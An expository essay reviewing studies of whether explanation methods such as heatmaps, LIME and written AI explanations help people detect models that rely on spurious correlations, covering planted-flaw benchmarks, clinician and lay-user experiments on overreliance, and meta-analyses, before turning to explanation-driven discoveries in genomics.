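In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a flaw by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they gave the network backgrounds without any animals, it chose the label that went with the background 97 per cent of the time.

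They compared the heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal heatmap that put all the relevance on the background. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal heatmap, which was weighted by each method's own heatmap of the bare background. This second comparison is more lenient because each method's own output helps determine the ideal it is compared with.

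Most of the methods assigned considerable relevance to the background. But Guided Backpropagation scored about as well as the plain gradient, and bamboo is full of edges, so a method that outlines whatever is in a picture could score well here without reflecting what the network does. Running the same comparison on a network without the planted flaw would help rule this out.

The methods failed on another planted fault. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures and compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with its heatmap from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a heatmap would hardly help anyone find the bad labels.

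Adebayo and colleagues also found that methods which pass back only positive relevance barely respond to changes in a network's upper layers. This may be because the relevance ends up split in nearly the same way wherever it starts. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B. A passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the A in the layer below and 30 per cent to the B, while B passes 40 per cent to the A and 60 per cent to the B. If all the relevance starts at A, the split one layer down is 70 to 30, and if it all starts at B, the split is 40 to 60. After three layers the splits are about 58 to 42 and 56 to 44. The positive-only variant of LRP, which the 2019 study used for video games, shares out relevance in this way.

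Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that the heatmaps of the background-reliant model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

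### Flaws that nobody suspects

In the 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues knew to look at the background. In 2022, they tested what happens when the person checking doesn't know what the flaw is. They used X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and planted a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

They tested known flaws by giving a flawed model pictures that contained the signal, and comparing its heatmaps with one that marked only the signal. To measure false alarms, they made the same comparison for a sound model. A useful method should score much higher for the flawed model. These are the results for the tag:

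| Method | Hands: flawed / sound | Knees: flawed / sound | Dogs: flawed / sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The difference is fairly clear for the hands and almost absent for the dogs, where the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the sound model. A checker who sees a highlighted tag on a dog picture therefore learns little about whether the model relies on it. Pasting the tag onto other pictures and counting how many change class would show whether it does. This measure is the spurious score, which anyone can compute once they suspect the tag.

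For unknown flaws, the paper compared the heatmaps of flawed and sound models on pictures without the signal. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The paper concludes that the methods do not reveal an unknown flaw. By its own rule of thumb, though, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps did differ. The conclusion still seems right in practice, because someone checking a model usually has no sound version to compare it with. Two sound networks trained from different random weights might also produce different heatmaps.

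Even researchers who knew about the blurred background could not use the heatmaps to detect the model's reliance on it, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is.

The study also tested two other explanation methods. In concept activation, a checker collects examples of a concept, such as pictures with a tag, and measures how sensitive the model's output is to that concept. This method detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, and raised few false alarms. When checkers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores showed no sign of the tag. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a decision. It revealed the flaw only if the checker chose a picture containing the signal and noticed that the top examples also contained the signal.

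Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Unwarned participants gave a flawed model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. Explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. With training-point ranking, they doubted a sound model just as much, also giving it a median of 3. Only warned participants who used concept activation rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2.

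### Evidence that people cannot see

A heatmap may contain evidence of a flaw that people overlook. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human checker with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could detect from a single explanation if a new network was flawed.

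In theory, the best possible classifier measures how much information the explanations contain. Its average loss, in bits, is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{flawed}}, P_{\text{sound}})$$

where P is the distribution of explanations from each kind of network and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Real classifiers often fell too far short of the best possible one for this formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, with 50 per cent meaning no better than guessing.

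The classifier correctly labelled 98.7 to 100 per cent of heatmaps for pictures of three-dimensional shapes, depending on the signal. It did almost as well on pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class, where a person would see nothing unusual. On flat shapes its overall accuracy was only 72 to 83 per cent.

These results show that heatmaps can carry information about a flaw even when they don't show where it is. The results don't quite support the paper's claim about unknown flaws, because the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same flaw. A better test would be to train it on some signals and see whether it recognised others.

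Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores of the earlier study. In one of their tests, perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 on the measure for known flaws, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, and small differences, such as those for the dog pictures, are hard to interpret.

Other researchers have built benchmarks in which they know where the correct evidence is. One is CLEVR-XAI, created by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek. According to BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin, it has 10,000 computer-generated pictures of geometric objects and 140,000 questions about them. If a question concerns one object, relevance assigned to the grey background counts as an error. LRP was among the best methods, which is encouraging, though Samek had helped to develop it.

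Such a benchmark scores heatmaps against the features a network should use, which may differ from those it actually uses. If a network got the right answer from a shadow, an accurate heatmap would highlight the shadow and score lower for it. Planted flaws avoid this problem when researchers confirm separately that the model relies on them.

### Simple and complex flaws

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared ways of finding and correcting spurious correlations when data are scarce. The study used four image datasets with planted correlations and one with a natural correlation. Each planted dataset had only 1,000 images. In the more severe versions, the spurious feature matched the class in 98 per cent of images, which left 8 exceptions per class for training and 2 for validation.

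The usual accuracy check missed the planted flaws. One task was to judge whether a small red square was dark or bright, but the brightness of the background nearly always predicted the answer. The network scored 97.5 per cent on validation pictures with the same correlation, but 51.1 per cent on a balanced test, where all combinations of square and background were equally common. The accuracy of a network that looked for cancer in tissue slides fell from 99.0 to 55.3 per cent, because it had learned the colour casts of slides from two hospitals.

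Delzer and Bender then tried to identify the exceptions with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups a model's heatmaps. It worked almost perfectly when the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. It did much worse on smiling and unsmiling faces, where the spurious feature was how opaque a watermark was. Among the unsmiling faces, only 20 per cent of the 30 pictures it picked out were exceptions. For hair colour, with the person's sex as the spurious feature, it produced no usable groups. The watermark result is surprising after the horse pictures, but only some of those had a source tag, whereas every picture here had a watermark.

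The researchers already knew what they were looking for and tried many settings. They drew the groups by hand because automatic grouping hardly ever worked. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results, so their failures are stronger evidence than their successes.

They also compared five methods of correcting the networks. Counterfactual knowledge distillation did best overall, coming first on six of the nine dataset versions. It alters a picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label. This method raised average accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent for the squares and from 51.3 to 79.6 per cent for the smiles.

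But it did not change average accuracy in one version of the tissue slides. There, retraining only the network's last layer on a small balanced set, without any explanations, raised average accuracy from 75.4 to 81.8. Bender had also helped to develop the winning method, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, who may be less reliable or have less time.

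### Laughter, wind and a clock

In the September study, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used sounds instead of pictures. They chose recordings in which a target sound naturally occurs with another: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings with the accompanying sound and another on recordings without it.

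Their explanation method silences short segments of a recording and measures how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording, which six audio-language models then describe. A language model then identifies descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of a class and keeps those given by at least three of the six models.

Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was absent, so the researchers counted these four as having learned shortcuts. The fifth, the dog classifier, had not learned to use the sound of the clock. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking". For the wind it gave only "continuous sound", which someone could interpret only by listening to the recordings. It never identified an accompanying sound for the dog classifier or for any of the five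 clean classifiers.

Performance on the birds fell from 0.889 on recordings with wind to 0.713 on those without. But the clean bird classifier, which was not trained on windy recordings, also did better on the windy ones, with 0.845 against 0.762. The windy recordings must have been easier for some other reason, so the wind probably explains only part of the drop.

The method raised no false alarms about the planted sounds, but for the clean applause classifier it also returned "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to the language models misidentifying applause, and "beep" to music that the method had cut off abruptly. Crowd noise could be a real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related tags. Someone who didn't know the right answer would have to investigate all three.

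With so few classifiers, the error rates are also very uncertain. A method that missed half of all shortcuts would still find four out of four about 6 per cent of the time.

### Editing out the suspected cue

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (August 2026) made causal testing part of their procedure for studying text classifiers, including ones that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cues were already in the data, but earlier research had established which ones the two models, BERT and RoBERTa, tend to use, so the answer was partly known, as in a planted test.

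UNMASK doesn't start from heatmaps. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep those that are associated with a label. For example, the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86. Another language model then edits the cue out of real examples without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure the average change in the probability of the label y that goes with the cue:

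$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p(y \mid x_i^{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

A cue counts as used if this probability falls by more than 0.03 and the fall is statistically significant.

Of ten cues that passed the statistical tests, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. On two sets of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 cues the researchers could test, although correlations in the data alone would have made all 13 suspect.

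In an audit of 100 edited examples, six no longer had their original label. If the model's answers changed completely in those six cases, the average probability could fall by 0.06, twice the threshold, so the results for cues with small effects are less certain. Ravuru and Srivastava add that an edit may change other properties of the text, and that they removed cues together when several occurred in one example. The measured effect is therefore an upper bound for each cue. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a short rule, such as writing style.

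A similar test can follow a heatmap, as it did for the horse classifier. In the 2022 study, it would have exposed the false alarms over the tag, but it would not have led anyone to suspect the blur. Causal tests reduce false alarms more easily than misses, because someone or something must first propose what to change.

### How natural flaws may differ

Researchers plant flaws strong enough for models to learn. The 2022 study compared models with spurious scores above 0.85 and below 0.1 and left out those in between. Natural flaws are often weaker. In Delzer and Bender's natural dataset, the task was to tell growing ovarian follicles from ones at an earlier stage. Size matched the stage in about 80 per cent of pictures, compared with 98 per cent for the squares. In the group where the network did worst, it still got about half of the pictures right, compared with 2 per cent for the squares.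 When a model relies on a flaw only some of the time, more of its heatmaps will look normal.

A pasted tag, like the source tag on the horse pictures, is also separate from the object the model should use. Size is a property of the follicle itself, so a heatmap that highlights the follicle doesn't show whether the model used its layers of cells, as it should, or its size.

Models trained on real data may have several flaws, and datasets with a planted flaw may also contain others. In the tissue slides, a black bar happened to appear only in pictures of healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped the pictures by the bar instead of by colour cast. It often grouped the faces by background colour. An experiment that counts only the planted flaw would record these groupings as failures, although the network may have been using the bar or the background. The true false-alarm rate could then be lower than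 the measured one.

Natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones when people have experience with similar flaws. A radiologist who has seen earlier models wrongly rely on hospital tags will look for this without a warning, whereas the 200 people who rated dog-breed classifiers had no such experience.

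## Experiments on whether people catch a flawed model

People can use an explanation to judge one decision, such as a diagnosis of pneumonia, or to judge the whole model before a hospital starts using it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, call these trusting a prediction and trusting a model. A doctor needs the right diagnosis for one patient, which even a flawed model may give, whereas an auditor needs to reject flawed models and approve sound ones. Most of the large experiments test how people judge single decisions, so their results may not hold for audits.

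### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

The best-known audit experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, which Ribeiro and colleagues trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

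The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, which greys out patches of a picture, records how the output changes, and shows the patches that contribute most to the predicted class. After seeing the explanations, they answered the questions again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
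|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Two students still did not name the snow in the end, but three trusted the classifier, so at least one student identified the flaw and trusted the classifier anyway.

The change is large for such a small group, but the study had no comparison group. Some students may have named snow the second time because they had longer to think, or because the repeated question hinted that they had missed something. Every student saw a bad model, so the experiment could not detect false alarms.

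A later version of the test, described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), dealt with the first problem by using a control group. This group saw a map of the picture's eye-catching regions, computed without the model. People who saw real explanations did better than the control group with every explanation method tested, so extra effort alone can't explain the benefit. But the test measured how well people learned to predict the model's answers, and someone can predict a flawed model's answers perfectly without deciding that it is unfit for use.

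Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people without machine-learning expertise to choose between two classifiers. Both sorted messages from online newsgroups into "atheism" and "Christianity". One had learned from the original messages, the other from a version with many misleading words removed:

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on websites about religion |
|---|---|---|
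| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers scored higher on the held-out test. It relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Crowd workers saw explanations for both classifiers side by side, with up to six words highlighted in each of six documents. They were good at picking the better classifier, whichever method had produced the explanations.

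Other crowd workers then improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and produced a classifier that did much better on the websites.

These results are more encouraging than those of the dog-breed experiment, in which people who had not been warned doubted a flawed model but did not reject it. However, the newsgroup task was easier. People could compare the flawed classifier with a better one, whereas a hospital may have only one model to assess. Also, anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, while a highlighted patch of a photograph can be hard to interpret.

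### A randomised study of hospital clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the bedside task on a much larger group in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

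In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations than when they had no AI. This gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. Predictions from systematically biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

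Clinicians followed the flawed model even though its explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A trained clinician knows that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia, so this case meets the condition that people know what the decision should be based on.

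This is strong evidence against relying on doctors at the bedside to catch a biased model. It is weaker evidence about audits, because the clinicians were diagnosing patients, not auditing the model, and each saw only nine cases, which gave them little chance to see a pattern repeat. The study was also a survey, in which mistakes harmed nobody. Clinicians might check the AI more carefully with a real patient, or less carefully on a busy ward.

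### Right advice and wrong advice

Accuracy over all cases can hide what an explanation does. Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. Let A be the share of these in which the person also gives the right answer, and R the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = aA + (1-a)R$$

An explanation that simply makes people more willing to follow advice reduces underreliance (rejecting right advice) but increases overreliance (following wrong advice). If the model is accurate, the explanation can still increase the total number of correct decisions.

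Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both sides. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 pictures, first or last without AI, and the model was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar pictures, or an explanation written by a large language model. The table gives the change in people's accuracy with each kind of help, in percentage points:

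| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Heatmaps made little difference in either direction. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right so often. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, written explanations would be a worse choice than the prediction alone when the model was right in less than about 58 per cent of cases.

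A model that relies on a spurious correlation can fall below that level for one group of patients while its overall accuracy stays high. For example, a classifier that relies on the marks doctors draw on skin might be wrong about most harmless moles that have them. A persuasive explanation would then do the most harm to the patients the flaw affects.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the skin disease. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5 per cent of cases without AI and improved by 21.5 percentage points with it. The prediction alone helped them most. Written explanations made lay people follow the AI's errors but did not have this effect on the physicians. Expertise probably helped, but the two groups did different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Divergent impacts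 of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (2026).

Some medical training may not be enough to catch a model's mistakes. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points in the 73 per cent of cases where the AI was right, but made decisions worse where it was wrong.

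Not every experiment finds this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People did not become measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. But the paper found no detectable difference between how explanations affected people's following of right advice and of wrong advice, so it warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

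### A claim that weakened on revision

Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues made a stronger claim this year. In the abstract of their paper's first version, they described a "Persuasion Paradox" and wrote that fluent explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from AI errors" in visual puzzles. They also reported that showing users the AI's probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and error recovery. They dropped the word "persuasion" in a revision on 18 August, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

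Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the puzzle experiment in full in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. One hundred university students, in five groups of 20, each worked on ten puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four, so each group had 80 chances to correct an error. Students who saw an explanation written by a language model corrected 13 of the AI's errors (16.2 per cent), while those who saw its probabilities for each answer corrected 30 (37.5 per cent).

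The test across all four groups with AI support gave p = .055, although the gap looks large. If the kind of support made no difference, results at least this uneven would occur about 5.5 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual limit of 5 per cent. The revised paper therefore reports no significant difference in error recovery between these groups, and none in accuracy. The groups were small, so these results don't rule out an effect.

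A more serious problem is that the groups received advice from different models. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers in the explanation group, and a network trained on these puzzles supplied them in the probability group. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

Even if the recovery rates are correct, which kind of support is better depends on how often the AI is right. Students agreed with 84.2 per cent of the AI's right answers in the explanation group and 75.8 per cent in the probability group. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time, and at that rate the formula gives an accuracy of 57.0 per cent with explanations and 60.5 per cent with probabilities. If the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time and the students had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 77.4 per cent with explanations and 72.0 per cent with probabilities.

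Explanations did much better in a separate experiment with 80 students, who answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions in ten:

| Help shown | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
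| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this experiment, students who saw the language model's explanations agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, so one of them is probably a mistake, but the difference in accuracy is large.

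Cohen and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises partly because a reader can compare an explanation of a logical argument with the argument on the page, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes to check it. They add that the tasks, models and explanations also differed.

### Brain scans

Radiologists can also check a mark on a scan directly, and a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that such marks helped. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an earlier preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), reported the results. Clinicians looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans, reading each scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan.

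*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers diagnosed brain scans with advice from an AI that was right in 80 per cent of cases. Rejecting right advice harmed their diagnoses more than accepting wrong advice did. Annotations reduced this underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

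The published trial's main result overstates the effect of the annotations. Compared with no AI, correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise a clinician's accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent. That estimate leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong, and because the baseline is no AI, much of the gain may come from the AI's prediction rather than the annotations.

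*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises another study of brain images, in which 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5 per cent of cases alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. An annotation that marks a possible bleed may be more useful than a heatmap because it directs the reader to something a radiologist can recognise. It may not show what the model's prediction depended on, but a doctor looking for a bleed may not need to know that.

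The brain-scan trial is consistent with the study of hospital clinicians. The trial's scan readers were too reluctant to follow advice that was usually right, so an explanation that persuaded them improved their work, whereas the clinicians who saw biased models needed a reason to reject advice. Both studies tested the bedside task, without asking anyone to approve or reject a model.

### Averages over many experiments

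Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people making decisions with AI. The analysis expresses each effect as a standardised difference, approximately

$$g = \frac{\text{mean with explanations} - \text{mean with AI advice alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with a small correction for sample size. Explanations added 0.09 to the benefit of AI advice, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a gain of just over one point. AI advice with explanations had a much larger effect, 0.52, when the comparison was with no support at all.

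Studies with a low risk of bias found a smaller effect (0.05) than those with a high risk (0.28). Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and its interval included zero. Explanations therefore do little for accuracy on average, though the average could also be near zero because they help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. Haag covered decision support and left out explanations that developers use to diagnose models, so we can't conclude from this result whether explanations help in audits.

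Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed 74 studies that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had collected, and asked whether people working with AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. If someone scores 70 alone and 76 with an AI that scores 80, the person has improved, but the combination still counts as a failure because the AI did better alone.

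When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the effect was −0.31. When they also learned the correct answer after each case, it was 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may teach people when the AI tends to be wrong, and explanations may give them something to connect with its errors. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, so this promising idea still needs a direct test. If it holds, it would help auditors, who usually have labelled examples, more than doctors, who may not learn the right diagnosis for weeks.

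*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that people and AI together beat either alone on every task it tested, but that explanations seemed no better than showing the AI's confidence. It also observed that many earlier successes with explanations came from tasks where the AI was much more accurate than people. In those cases, letting the AI decide alone would have worked better.

### Why people accept a bad explanation

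An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each visual puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

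People also accept explanations that sound right. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but irregular mole that their model misclassified as a melanoma. The written explanation was that one half did not match the other. This was roughly true, and asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, so a lay reader had no obvious reason to object. The neat outlines from Guided Backpropagation can mislead people in a similar way.

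Checking takes effort too. SmarterArticles describes five studies from 2023 in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. They argued that people weigh the cost of engaging with an explanation against its benefit, and found that overreliance varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. In simplified form, a person checks the AI's answer if

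$$p \times L > c$$

where p is how likely the person thinks an error is, L is the loss that checking would prevent and c is the effort of checking. Say an error would cost 100 and checking costs 3. Someone who thinks the AI is wrong one time in 20 expects to save 5 and will check. If a fluent explanation lowers that estimate to one in 50, the expected saving falls to 2 and the person stops. A good explanation lowers c instead, by pointing to something the reader can verify at a glance.

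This account fits the LSAT results and the brain scans fairly well. It does not fully explain the study of hospital clinicians, where the explanation was implausible and did not seem hard to check. The clinicians may not have known how to read a heatmap, or may have ignored it. They may also have been too unsure of the diagnosis to act on their doubts, since knowing that bone density is irrelevant doesn't tell a clinician what the patient has. Among the 27 puzzle-solvers, those with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those with the highest confidence.

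The students who saw the huskies were in an easier position because they could recognise the animals themselves, had studied machine learning, and only had to say whether the classifier was any good. To test whether the last difference matters, researchers could show clinicians the same biased predictions and explanations, and ask half of them to diagnose the patients and the other half whether their hospital should use the model. If only the second half caught the flaw, hospitals would do better to have clinicians inspect explanations before buying a model than to put a heatmap beside every diagnosis.

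## Discoveries followed up in new patients or in the laboratory

The second reason that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave for explaining a model is that people may learn something new from it. In biology and medicine, the evidence for such a discovery comes in three strengths:

- An explanation may recover a fact that people had already established in other ways. This shows that the method can work but adds nothing to the subject.
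- A new association may replicate, meaning that it also holds in patients or samples that played no part in finding it.
- Researchers may confirm a prediction experimentally, by changing something in the laboratory and getting the expected result.

### The splice-site classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues chose an example of recovery. Before a cell makes a protein from a gene, it copies the gene and cuts stretches called introns out of the copy. Splice sites are the places where introns begin and end. In *SVM2Motif*, Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues (2015) trained a support vector machine to tell splice sites from other places in human DNA. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. Each input was a sequence of 141 letters, each A, C, G or T.

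The classifier compares sequences by counting the short pieces they share in the same positions. Its score for a sequence x adds up one weight for each piece that the sequence contains:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\sum_{i} w\left(x[i]^l,\, i\right)$$

where x[i]^l is the piece of l letters that starts at position i. In principle anyone could read these weights, but there are about a thousand possible pieces of five letters at every position, and about a million of ten.

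Vidovic and colleagues therefore started from a measure of how much a piece y at position j changes the average score of random DNA, X:

$$Q(y,j) = E\left[s(X) \mid y \text{ at } j\right] - E\left[s(X)\right]$$

If random sequences score 0.2 on average, and those with CAG at position 58 average 1.1, CAG has an importance of 0.9 at that position. Many important pieces overlap because they belong to one longer pattern, called a motif. To find the motif, the software takes a candidate, calculates the importances it would produce, and adjusts it until these importances are as close as possible to the classifier's.

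The resulting motif closely matched the one for splice sites in JASPAR, a database of known motifs. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, it scored between 98.5 and 98.9, depending on the amount of training data. MEME, a standard tool that finds recurring patterns without training a classifier, scored between 90.0 and 94.8. Explaining a classifier therefore matched the known motif more closely than searching for it directly, but it did not give biologists a new motif. Vidovic and colleagues left the motif's biological function to later research.

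The explanation also left out two letters that matter in the cell. Every sequence in the data, whether or not it was a splice site, had an A and a G at positions 60 and 61. These letters could not help the classifier tell the classes apart, so Vidovic and colleagues added them to the motif by hand. Researchers may build datasets this way on purpose. *Improving the Caenorhabditis elegans Genome Annotation Using Machine Learning* describes a similar classifier for a worm. The negative examples there also contained AG, presumably so that the classifier had to learn something less obvious. Anyone who treats relevance scores as a list of what matters in nature can miss features that are the same in both classes, and can also include suppressor variables, which may score highly although they are unrelated to the label.

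Vidovic, Kloft and colleagues (2017), in *ML2Motif*, extended the method to other models, including neural networks, and recovered the same motif. They then tried it on enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. They had no known enhancer motif for comparison. The data contained 1,484 enhancers and an equal number of other sequences. The explanations highlighted long runs of the letter G, and two of the extracted motifs alone separated enhancers from the other sequences better than an earlier published method.

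Vidovic and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that runs of G are "the key for understanding enhancers". Their test shows only that these runs distinguish the enhancers from the other sequences in one collection. The result would be the same if the other sequences happened to come from parts of the genome with less G.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

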